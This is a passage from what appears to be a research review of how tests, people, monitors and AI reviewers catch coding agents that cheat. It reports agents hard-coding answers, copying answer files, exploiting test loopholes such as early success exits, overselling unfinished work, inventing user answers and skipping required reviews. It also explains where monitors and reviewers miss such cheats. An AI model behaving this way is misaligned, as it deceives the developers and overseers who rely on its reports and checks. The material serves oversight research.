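| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models. Any one of the small increases could be chance, but chance does not easily explain a rise in all 13. Cheating also jumped at the fifth step of a job, the first step whose result the agent could not check itself.

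The two DeepSeek models were developed from the same base model, and the one trained further mainly by reinforcement learning cheated far more. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning and found that cheating rose by 32% to 170% in relative terms, most steeply in coding tasks. Reinforcement learning makes agents better at long tasks, but it also seems to make them more likely to cheat.

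A reader who recognises every shortcut would need a sample of 383 standard jobs, but only 58 hard ones, to have a 90% chance of seeing DeepSeek-V3 take one. People with limited time should probably start with the hardest jobs, even though each takes longer to read.

Many of these shortcuts don't show up in the finished work. In one run, o3 found a file containing the answer and copied it. The answer was correct, and Thaman detected the shortcut only because his software logged which files the agent had opened. When he restricted which files agents could read and tightened the checks, the average rate of shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no significant drop in honest successes. At least for shortcuts someone has thought of, this takes much less work than reading the code, though Thaman expects it to help less as models improve.

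*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) also found that attempts to obtain the answer instead of working it out were concentrated on the hardest problems, even in an environment where no answer could leak. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents to be reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

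METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, reports that agents had cheated in some of the apparently successful runs on METR's long tasks. It concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job, or to look as though they had.

METR (2026) also shows how much a successful run can distort a measurement if nobody reads it. In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard tooling. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long people need) that it completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating runs.

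| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Someone who looked only at the test results would have arrived at the last one.

### Lower rates in newer models

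*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 difficult programming-contest problems in a folder where they could read and edit the tests. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the newer ones cheated less, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't cheat at all on problems with clear instructions. Thaman's standard jobs show the same pattern.

Both studies, however, used fixed tasks, which get easier for each new model. Gabor and colleagues caution that cheating may have moved to harder problems instead of declining. The two Claude 4.5 models did cheat on the hard versions in Thaman's benchmark, though rarely, which slightly supports this. Gabor and colleagues also saw no clear trend over time across all the developers they tested, and METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol came later than either benchmark's newest model. The most likely reading is that newer Claude models cheat less on routine work.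 That matters because most pull requests are routine, but it is weak evidence about the large, difficult changes that people are least able to read.

A falling rate of misbehaviour can also be a bad sign. As with o3, METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so overtly, since OpenAI's monitoring had picked up incidents and OpenAI had shared them. METR says that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to avoid detection.

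### What maintainers add to tests

The most direct comparison of tests and human readers is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 past issues from open-source projects, and a model solves an issue if its proposed change, or patch, passes the project's tests. METR paid four active maintainers of three of those projects to review AI patches as they would any pull request. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The AI patches came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

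METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a patch is bad. METR corrected for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of issues, its adjusted score is 50%.

After this correction, the models still scored about 24 points lower with maintainers than on the tests, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

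Their reasons varied. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the reported problem. Tests are supposed to catch the last two kinds of fault. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers also flagged more of its passing patches as not working. For later Claude models, more of the complaints were about quality.

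This is good evidence that reading adds something to tests, but it doesn't measure how well people catch cheats. The maintainers were deciding whether to merge, and METR doesn't report how many of the rejected patches were attempts to fool the tests. The models also had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. The changes were small, too. The human fixes averaged about 17 lines, which takes five minutes to read at 200 lines an hour. METR had earlier compared tests with its own staff's review on 18 much harder tasks, where the changes averaged over 500 lines, but it used only one model. Nobody has yet shown what maintainers would find in changes of that size from several models, or in a million-line port.

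### Held-out tests, AI judges and people

Gabor and colleagues used the same code to compare several ways of catching cheats. They withheld 30% of each problem's tests (at most ten), watched for edits to the test files, and asked AI judges to read each problem and the agent's final solution. People then reviewed 27 cases, most of which an automatic method had flagged.

The held-out tests were worse at identifying cheating than one might expect. Across three commercial agents, 14 solutions passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Seven were cheats, three were partial solutions that worked on small inputs and guessed on large ones, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The held-out tests also missed three of Claude Code's partial solutions, which passed every test. In other cases the agent hard-coded answers so incompletely that it failed the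 visible tests as well, so a search for solutions that failed only held-out tests would have skipped them.

The AI judges did very well on problems with clear instructions. GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no cheats that the researchers knew of, and two older models made no errors. On nine problems whose tests were wrong or too strict, most of the judges missed two cheats, partly because they hadn't seen the tests.

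These results are less conclusive than they look. The set used to score the judges contained only 12 confirmed cheats. Human verdicts were treated as the correct answers, so human review was not itself compared with the other methods. People also reviewed few of the solutions that no automatic method had flagged, so a cheat that all of those methods missed would usually have gone uncounted. Contest programs are short and self-contained, so an AI judge or a person can understand one without further context. Gabor and colleagues expect larger codebases to be harder to judge, and note that other researchers had less success with AI judges there.

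*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen models, argues that a good check should be practical to use at scale, faithful to what people want, and hard to game, but that most methods meet only two of these criteria. Tests scale easily and are fairly hard to game, but they cover only a small part of what people want. AI judges scale easily and are faithful, but a model trained against one learns to exploit it. Expert reviewers are faithful and hard to game, but they are too slow to use at scale.

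This is mostly argument, but the team's training runs give some support to the point about AI judges. When a judge scored web pages from screenshots and source code, models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. This didn't happen when the judge received a record of the page in use, with buttons clicked and forms filled in.

The team also measured shortcuts on three versions of SWE-bench. A model trained without monitoring used a flagged shortcut, such as looking up the original fix, to pass the tests in 28.57% of attempts. After training with a monitor that penalised such behaviour, the figure was 0.56%, and passes without a flagged shortcut rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. A person reading only the diffs would have been unlikely to notice the difference, because a copied fix can be a good patch. The monitor examined the agent's commands and network traffic instead.

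The weakness is that the counts came from the same monitor, which was updated as new tricks appeared. Baker and colleagues' experiment showed that a model under this kind of pressure can keep cheating in ways the monitor doesn't detect. The overall pass rate, counting both kinds of pass, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, which hints that hidden cheating isn't the full explanation here. A model that had merely hidden its shortcuts would probably have kept those passes.

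The Qwen team also used human reactions for training. It collected 125,528 sessions between a coding assistant and senior engineers at its company, had an AI label the engineers' replies as positive, negative or neutral, and trained models on the results. About 20% of replies after the opening request were negative and 3.5% were positive. The models improved on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 points on one of them. This correction loop doesn't require anyone to file a report, and most of the reviewers described so far have lacked one like it. But engineers can object only to faults they notice. *The Verification Horizon* lists accepting a result and moving straight on to the next request as an example of implicit approval. If an engineer does that without reading the code, a successful cheat could enter the training data as good work.

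## Transcripts of agents at work: false reports and weakened checks

A developer who doesn't read the diff usually still reads the agent's closing message, and a reviewer reads the pull request description. The agent often wrote both, so they are not independent evidence about the code, and people depend on them more when they read less of the diff. For the delivery function that handles only three weights, an agent could truthfully write that it had added the function and that all the tests passed. Someone who read only that message would probably approve the change.

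Researchers can check such messages against the transcript. If an agent reports that tests passed when it never ran them, the transcript shows this even when the code looks fine. Two large studies from 2026 used transcripts of real sessions, in which developers gave agents ordinary work.

### What Transluce counted

Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for studying AI systems, examined about 8,600 sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026). Roughly 5,000 came from SWE-chat, a public dataset of sessions that developers had agreed to share. The rest came from Transluce itself.

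Under Transluce's definition, an agent *oversells* its work if a reasonable user who read only its messages would think the work was more complete or better tested than it was. The agent must have had access to the accurate information, but it need not have intended to mislead. A warning counts only if it names the specific gap, so inviting the user to report any issues doesn't excuse an agent that never ran the tests. A false claim still counts if the agent corrects it later.

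In one severe case, a user had started a planning process in which the agent had to ask questions and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken and returned an empty answer 16 times. Each time, the agent invented the user's choice. It saved the choices to a file and presented a summary. The user wrote back, confused, because no question had appeared. In a much milder case, an agent listed a menu link under "Verified working", although it couldn't see the page without logging in. It had written the link and the site had updated, so the claim was probably true. Transluce counted the case but marked it as a close call.

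Transluce also looked for *monitor evasion*, which means weakening a check on the agent's own work without the user's permission. Skipping a check counts even if the agent openly admits it, and a general instruction to get the job done doesn't count as permission. In the severe cases, agents skipped required reviews, switched off checks or recorded approvals that nobody had given.

Either behaviour counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. For example, a false claim would be flagrant if the agent's reasoning showed that it knew the claim was false, and the consequences would be serious if unreviewed code went live.

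### How an AI judge labelled the sessions

An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, labelled the transcripts. Transluce developed its instructions in four steps:

1. Staff read individual sessions, chose the two behaviours and described them informally.
2. Claude Fable turned each description into detailed instructions with worked examples, which staff corrected by hand.
3. Staff tried the instructions on 100 random sessions, checked the cases marked severe, compared the results with a small set they had labelled themselves, and revised the instructions over several rounds.
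4. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best case against each severe label and decided whether to overturn it. Staff reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again.

Most of this checking targeted false alarms among the severe cases, so the severe rates are probably more reliable than the overall ones. Transluce doesn't report how often the finished judge agrees with people or how many cases it misses. The judge was a Claude model, and nearly all the SWE-chat sessions also used Claude models. GPT-5.6 Sol could correct an unfair severe label, but it didn't look for cases the judge had missed.

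| Share of sessions | SWE-chat | Transluce's own |
|---|---|---|
| Any overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Any monitor evasion | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The often-repeated figure of about 2% for each severe behaviour therefore applies only to SWE-chat. Transluce doesn't explain why its own sessions look so much better. Its staff may have given the agents different kinds of work or supervised them more closely, or their projects may have had fewer review rules to break.

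One unverified claim in an otherwise accurate summary is enough to count a whole session toward the 34.7%, so the figure isn't the share of agents' reports that are false. But if the judge is right, someone who relied only on the agent's messages would have been misled about something in about a third of the SWE-chat sessions. By the sampling formula, a person who recognises every case needs to compare messages with transcripts in only six random SWE-chat sessions for a 90% chance of finding overselling, and in 127 for the same chance of finding a severe case.

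The evasion rates are harder to interpret. One user accounts for almost half of the severe cases in SWE-chat, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit rules about code review. Leaving out those cases would lower the rate from 1.9% to roughly 1%. But many of the other sessions had no review or monitoring to evade, so the rate among sessions with a check must be higher than 1.9%.

About 78% of the SWE-chat sessions judged for overselling used Claude Opus 4.6. The newer Opus 4.7 oversold in 17.4% of its sessions, half the rate of Opus 4.6, but only 46 sessions used it, and people use different models for different tasks. Transluce warns against comparing models on this data.

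Some cases stayed ambiguous even with the full transcript. Agents often justified skipping a test by saying that its failure was unrelated to their change, but they seldom checked whether it had failed before the change. Transluce didn't have the full codebases, so it couldn't always tell how much a skipped test mattered. Misleading omissions in reports were also hard to catch, because the judge had to search the entire transcript to establish that a step was missing.

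### Failures that developers objected to

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for failures by searching for developers' complaints in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from SWE-chat, so their data partly overlaps with Transluce's.

GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted every episode in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. It then rechecked each episode and discarded those that the conversation didn't support, which left 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

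Agents broke an explicit instruction in 38% of episodes and misread what the developer wanted in 27%. In 23%, they misreported their own work, usually by claiming success too early. For example, an agent would describe a feature as finished, but it would still fail when the developer tried it. An episode could fall into more than one category.

In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was to the developer's time and trust. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, although GPT-5.4 agreed with the experts less on severity (64%) than on any other label. In cases where the conversation showed how a problem ended, the agent fixed it only after the developer pushed back 91.5% of the time and corrected itself unprompted 3% of the time.

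Those last figures partly follow from the method, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that agents need people to correct them. Tang and colleagues recorded a failure only if a developer objected to it, so mistakes the agent noticed and fixed itself would seldom appear in the data. Also, the outcome of the problem was visible in the conversation for only 9% of episodes.

The method also misses any failure that nobody noticed. Suppose an agent claims to have run the security tests when it hasn't, and the developer believes it and merges the change. Nobody objects, so the study finds nothing wrong with the session. The recorded rate depends on developers as well as on agents:

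recorded rate = true rate × share of failures that developers notice and object to

If an agent misreports its work in 20% of sessions and developers object to half of those reports, the recorded rate is 10%. If the developers read less and object to only a quarter, the recorded rate falls to 5%, though the agent misreports just as often. Transluce's judge avoids this problem because it compares the agent's claims with the transcript, whether or not the user complained.

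Tang and colleagues found that episodes per developer message declined between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents probably improved, but developers may also have noticed less. The mix of sessions also changed, with more of the later ones taking place on the command line, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks. The study recorded 0.051 episodes per message there, compared with 0.132 in code editors.

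As the overall rate fell, inaccurate self-reports became a larger share of the remaining episodes. They did not necessarily become more common. If 100 episodes with 20 false reports become 60 episodes with 15, the share rises from 20% to 25% while the number falls. The observed rise is statistically significant only when editor and command-line sessions are combined. Inaccurate self-reports made up 27% of episodes on the command line and 20% in editors, so the shift to the command line may explain part of the rise.

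Even so, the growing share is a bad sign for people who rely on reports. If code improves faster than the reports on it, developers will have fewer chances to catch a wrong report and will probably come to trust reports too much. Tang and colleagues suggest that current training may reward working code and claims of completion because honest reporting is harder to score.

Failures also tended to recur in the same project. After a session with at least one failure, the next session in that repository had a 52% chance of another, compared with 34% after a session without one. Some projects are harder than others, which could explain much of the difference. But the pattern also suggests that developers' objections often fixed the immediate problem without changing how the agent worked the next time.

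### Work that looks better than it is

Transluce took the idea for its study from *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt argues that AI systems are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing good work, especially when the work is hard to check. He relied mostly on his own experience of giving Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long, difficult tasks.

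In one example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for something to finish. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its summary, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

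The diff for this change would contain many reasonable new functions, and a reviewer would have to notice that nothing used them. The disconnected databases that Zhao and colleagues describe were hard to spot for a similar reason. The reviewer would have learned more from one accurate sentence in the summary than from an hour reading the diff.

Another agent ran a script to set up new machines, saw it fail, and reported that the task was done. Greenblatt found out when he tried to use the machines. On a third project, several agents had tried in parallel to raise a score, and one had cheated blatantly. Greenblatt told another agent to describe the attempts and merge them. It didn't clearly mention the cheating, so he wasted time on merging the attempts and tuning the result. When he asked about cheating, the agent identified it at once.

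In all three examples, the agent answered accurately when Greenblatt asked it a direct question. Reviewers could therefore learn a lot with little effort by asking an agent what it left unfinished and whether any of its results depend on a shortcut. They would need to check the answers, because an agent's write-up sometimes misled the AI reviewers he used as well. Later agents may also answer less honestly than these did in 2026 if training starts to reward them for hiding their mistakes.

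Greenblatt doesn't think these models were deliberately sabotaging his work. He calls the pattern *apparent-success-seeking* and suspects that it comes from training on tasks that are hard to grade. One reader of the essay argued more formally that training can favour real success over apparent success only as far as the grader can tell them apart. If it can't, both earn the same reward, and appearing to succeed is usually less work. A developer who approves changes after reading only the summary can't tell them apart either, which matters for training if a company uses developers' reactions as a signal, as the Qwen team did.

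An employee of an AI company replied to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* on the forum LessWrong. The employee didn't dispute Greenblatt's observations but thought the essay should have given more weight to the good news. According to the employee, current models don't secretly work against their training or oversight, don't take strategic steps to cover up mistakes, and usually admit them when asked. Greenblatt agreed that models usually admit their mistakes but was less sure about some of the other claims. He thought some OpenAI models had tried fairly hard to work out what would score well in training.

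Greenblatt remarked that he would consider a human colleague who behaved like this pathologically dishonest. Another commenter objected that a hundred junior programmers might each make the same mistake once and learn from it, and nobody would call them all dishonest. That is a fair point about character, but the comparison doesn't hold for review, because a junior who has been corrected will usually remember it, while a new session with the same model starts without the correction unless somebody has changed its instructions or training.

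Greenblatt's claim about speed is the weakest part of his argument. His examples show that some work was worse than it looked, but not that the gap between appearance and quality is growing. His tasks changed around the time he switched from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, so his comparison of the two models is uncertain. He also says that his tasks were unusual and that people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming would see these problems much less. Tang found that developers objected less often over time, which suggests improvement unless they were noticing fewer of the problems.

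Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year. He expects similar problems to persist on tasks where even experts can't easily tell good work from bad. If he is right, reports will become more reliable on routine pull requests first, and people may then extend the trust they develop there to large, difficult changes.

### Monitoring agents instead of reading diffs

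An AI developer can have another model read every transcript, including the parts that an ordinary reviewer never sees. OpenAI described such a system for its staff's coding agents in March 2026 (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). After a session ends, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the agent's reasoning and tool use. It flags behaviour that seems inconsistent with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules, and people review the suspicious cases.

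OpenAI said that the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that the more serious cases went to people for review within 30 minutes. It had found agents that were too eager to get around restrictions in order to finish a task, but no sabotage or scheming.

The person who reviews a flagged session can see much more than a code reviewer does. The transcript can show that an agent copied an answer even when the finished code gives no sign of it. The finding also reaches the company that trains the model, which most code reviewers' findings don't. But nobody has to look at the sessions that the monitor passes. Because the monitor looks for misconduct, it would probably also pass many changes that are merely wrong, such as Bun's misplaced assertion. It also runs after the session, when the agent may already have done some harm.

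It's unclear how much the monitor misses. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged everything employees reported on their own, as well as cases they hadn't reported. That is a fairly easy test, because employees can report only what they notice. A better test would have people read a random sample of the sessions the monitor had passed. The monitor may also share blind spots with the agents it watches, since they come from the same developer. OpenAI has tried to reduce this risk by running several monitors, including older models, on each session.

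This kind of monitoring also depends on reasoning that the monitor can understand. Such reasoning helped GPT-4o catch far more cheats in Baker and colleagues' experiment. *Monitorability* is the researchers' term for how well a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning what the model is doing. OpenAI has published tests of monitorability and included results for o3 and several GPT-5 models in those models' system cards. It also released data and code so that other developers can run the tests, although some of the tests rely on private data.

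Training that rewards or punishes what a model writes in its reasoning can make the model harder to monitor. OpenAI tries to avoid this, but disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that strong enough training pressure on reasoning would cause a loss.

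In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor. When a monitor finds nothing wrong, that is therefore weaker evidence that Astra behaved well. This gives people more reason to check its commands and code, even if Astra misbehaves no more often than earlier models.

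## Evaluations of AI reviewers: a second check or a transfer of trust

OpenAI's monitor reads whole transcripts, but most software teams have nothing like it. They may have an *AI reviewer*, an AI system that comments on, approves or rejects pull requests, usually based on the same diff a person would see. The AI reviewer adds a second check if it catches cheats that people miss and people keep reading the code as before. But if people start to approve whatever it passes, they have mostly moved their trust from one AI system to another.

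### What an AI reviewer sees and returns

Most current AI reviewers are agents themselves. They get the diff, the pull request's title and description, and a copy of the repository to search. Some also get test results or a specification, such as the bug report the change is supposed to resolve, and some can run the code.

An AI reviewer returns either findings alone or findings with a verdict. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), the AI reviewer listed findings by severity, which a developer could act on or ignore. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) asked for a pass or fail verdict as well as findings, and a team can use that verdict to block a merge. A person still has a chance to catch what the AI reviewer missed if it only advises, but not if its verdict decides the merge.

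On GitHub, AI reviewers have mostly been advisers. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, examined 3,109 agent-written pull requests and found none that an AI reviewer had approved or rejected on its own. But the company that He and colleagues studied began to approve some changes automatically, and Manji's agents approved changes from his account.

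Yang and colleagues also logged what ten models did while reviewing. About 75% of their steps were reading or searching, and only 8% ran code. An AI reviewer is therefore mostly a fast reader, and it would probably struggle with the same code that human readers do, such as Bun's assertion, which looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

### What developers do with its comments

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest field study. It covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025, each attached to a particular block of changed lines. AI reviewers started 56% of the conversations, and over 95% of their opening comments pointed out a defect or proposed an improvement. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their opening comments asked what the code was for or why it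 was there.

About 86% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment. A reviewer on GitHub can attach a ready-made edit to a comment, and developers adopted edits from AI reviewers much less often than those from human reviewers. The adoption counts in the table are approximate because they were calculated from the shares.

| Suggested edits | From people | From AI reviewers |
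|---|---|---|
| All edits | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Number adopted | 14,500 | 14,600 |
| Edits to fix a defect | 616 | 33,019 |
| Share adopted | 53.7% | 16.7% |
| Number adopted | 330 | 5,500 |

Despite their low adoption rate, AI reviewers contributed about as many adopted edits as people did, and far more that fixed defects. The defect comparison overstates their advantage, because a person who finds a serious fault often describes it in words and leaves the author to fix it.

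Some of the rejected suggestions had also identified real problems. Zhong and colleagues sorted 383 unadopted AI suggestions by the reasons people gave in reply. In 28.7% of cases the suggested code was wrong, and in 16.4% it was unnecessary, but in 24% the developer fixed the problem in a different way. The sample excludes suggestions that nobody answered, which may well have been worse.

*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with older tools. Valid comments from people led to code changes 60% of the time, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% for those from AI reviewers, depending on the tool. When so many comments go unused, developers learn to skip them, which makes cheats harder to catch. They could miss a warning that a function returns stored answers, because it would arrive in the same format and from the same account as five suggestions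 they had good reason to ignore.

Chowdhury and colleagues compared merge rates for pull requests that had comments but no formal decision. Projects merged 68.37% of the 1,176 pull requests on which only people had commented, and 45.20% of the 281 on which only AI reviewers had. Where both had commented, the rate was between 61% and 68%. They then searched the comments on 98 abandoned, AI-reviewed pull requests for words associated with serious problems, such as crashes and security holes. In 60.2% of these pull requests, at most 30% of the comments contained such words.

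They conclude that noisy comments contribute to pull requests being abandoned, but their data can't really support this. They didn't do the same count for merged pull requests, where noise might be just as common. A pull request with no human comments may also be one that nobody wanted, whatever the AI reviewer wrote. And a lower merge rate isn't bad in itself, since a good reviewer stops bad changes.

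The evidence on speed conflicts. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, published in July 2026, covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 projects. Decisions tended to come faster when an AI agent started the review or several took part, but review quality did not improve. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments, yet pull requests took longer on average to close. Faster decisions without better reviews would be expected if people relied on the AI reviewer instead of reading the code, but they could also occur if projects sent their simplest changes through AI review first.

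### How many faults get past it

Field data can't give a miss rate, because review comments cover only the faults that someone found. Yang and colleagues therefore started with known bugs. They searched the history of 98 open-source repositories for confirmed and fixed bugs, and traced each one back to the pull request that introduced it. Half of the 1,000 bugs had been caught in review, and the rest had been discovered after the merge. They then gave an AI reviewer each original pull request without telling it that there was a bug, and three AI judges decided whether any of its top five findings described the bug.

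The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9%. Five months earlier, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 47.7%. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took ten minutes.

| Share of bugs found | Bugs caught in review | Bugs discovered after merge | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human reviewers | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Either | 100% | 64.2% | 82.1% |

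According to the table, Opus 5 would have caught nearly two thirds of the bugs that the original reviewers missed. This doesn't mean that Opus 5 is a better reviewer than a person, because the human figures follow from how the benchmark was built.

The true miss rate is probably higher than 28%. The benchmark contains only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, so it might have left out a bug like the delivery function that undercharges for some parcels. It also doesn't count false alarms. Detection fell by up to 25.5% on 800 more bugs from two large private repositories at one company. Only 23% of those bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the public repositories. AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of file, which are also the changes that people find hardest to review and most need help with.

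Shen and colleagues tested AI reviewers on code that passes its tests without doing the whole job, which is closer to cheating. They took 90 agent-written patches for Django, a web framework, that had all passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. After stronger tests and a later recheck of every label, 55 were classed as wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at three settings for *effort*, which controls how much work a model does before it answers. The table shows the share of wrong patches each model accepted.

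| Effort | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 67% | 65% | 78% |
| Medium | 47% | 60% | 64% |
| High | 45% | 49% | 51% |

Opus rejected only two of the 35 correct patches at each setting, so it erred heavily on the side of acceptance. At low effort, it gave no reasoning for 18 of its 70 approvals, which looks a lot like a person clicking "approve". If one incoming patch in six is wrong, which is about the rate for Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests, accepting only the patches Opus approves at medium effort would reduce the share of wrong patches among those accepted from 16.7% to 9.1%.

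The labels are the weak point, because for 32 of the 55 patches labeled wrong, the bug report may not have required what the failing test checked. It clearly did for only six. Some of the approvals counted as misses could therefore have been reasonable, and all three models did better where the requirement was clear. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes software for running AI reviews, so they had no obvious reason to make AI reviewers look bad.

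### When reviewers miss the same faults

A team could respond to a high miss rate by adding another reviewer, but this helps less if both reviewers make the same mistakes.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of cheats. If their errors are independent, the second misses 20% of whatever the first let through, so the pair misses 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss exactly the same cheats, the pair misses 20% and the second reviewer has added nothing. In between, for two reviewers with the same miss rate,

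joint miss rate = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

where *m* is the miss rate of each and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones.

| Correlation (ρ) | Cheats missed by both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 120 |
| 1 | 200 |

The results of Yang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much the bugs missed by a person and by an AI reviewer overlap. Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 35.8% of those they had missed. If the errors were independent, these two rates would be equal, and the pair would miss about 14% of all the bugs. The pair actually missed 17.9%, which implies a correlation of about 0.17. So a person and an AI reviewer tend to miss the same bugs only slightly more often than chance would predict, and each catches many that the other misses. People were better than the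 AI reviewers at spotting code that would be hard to maintain and worse at spotting severe bugs.

Two AI reviewers seem to be much more alike. Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 of the patches a second time at high effort, and none of its verdicts changed. With only 20 repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%, but a second run of the same model looks nearly worthless as a check.

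A software bug had wrongly dropped three patches from the sample in the same experiment, so the researchers later had all three models review them at every effort setting. All 27 reviews accepted the patch, although two of the three patches were wrong. If the nine reviews of a wrong patch were independent, with the acceptance rates in the table above, all nine would accept it less than 1% of the time. Two patches are a very small sample, but nine approvals from one model family clearly weren't nine separate pieces of evidence.

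Pooling reviews by models from different developers may not help more than pooling several reviews by one model. When Yang and colleagues pooled three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of bugs in the top five findings rose by an average of 3.5 percentage points over a single review. When they pooled reviews by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the gain was 2.5 points. Both versions cost about three and a half times as much as one review. Each time, a coordinating agent merged the three reviews into one list and may have discarded good findings, so this is only weak evidence that the models miss the same bugs.

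The AI reviewers probably make the same errors partly because they read the same misleading text. On a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the condition was meant to do. On another task, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. An agent that oversells its work in the description can therefore mislead several AI reviewers at once, even if different companies trained them.

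Shared training data may matter too. Shen and colleagues found that Opus 5.5, given only the text of a bug report, could reproduce about two thirds of the new lines in the official fix, presumably because it had seen the fix in training. Reviews that relied on such memories accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% for other reviews. The patches in those reviews might have been harder, but a reviewer could also plausibly accept a wrong patch because it resembles the fix it remembers. The agent that wrote the patch may well have remembered the same fix.

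It is less clear whether models are more lenient towards code from their own family. Researchers who use AI judges often assume they are, and Yang and colleagues used judges from three developers for this reason. The reviewers in Shen's experiment were all Claude models, so the experiment offers no comparison with models from another family.

### Self-review and a separate verifier

In Zhong and colleagues' data, AI reviewers rarely commented on pull requests that agents had submitted from their own accounts, but when they did, the reviewing agent had also written the code in 94% of the 928 conversations. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent catches reward hacking when it reviews its own work, and whether a separate AI reviewer does better.

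The researchers first used reinforcement learning to train small models on programming problems, with a test program that had three known loopholes. A model could exploit one with the familiar trick of ending the program early with a success signal, and another by adding a settings file that makes the testing software report failed tests as passed. The researchers counted a solution as a hack only if it contained one of the tricks, passed the tests with the loopholes, and failed a stricter set without them.

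One of these models then wrote plans for 13 other models, which had not been trained to cheat, to turn into code. In the version where planner and coder could both revise their work, the coders produced a hack on between 2% and 41% of the problems. With an honest planner, they produced almost none. The researchers then added two kinds of review:

- In *self-review*, a prompt asked the coder after each attempt whether its code solved the problem or got around the tests, and let it submit a new version. Every coder produced fewer hacks, but most still produced some.
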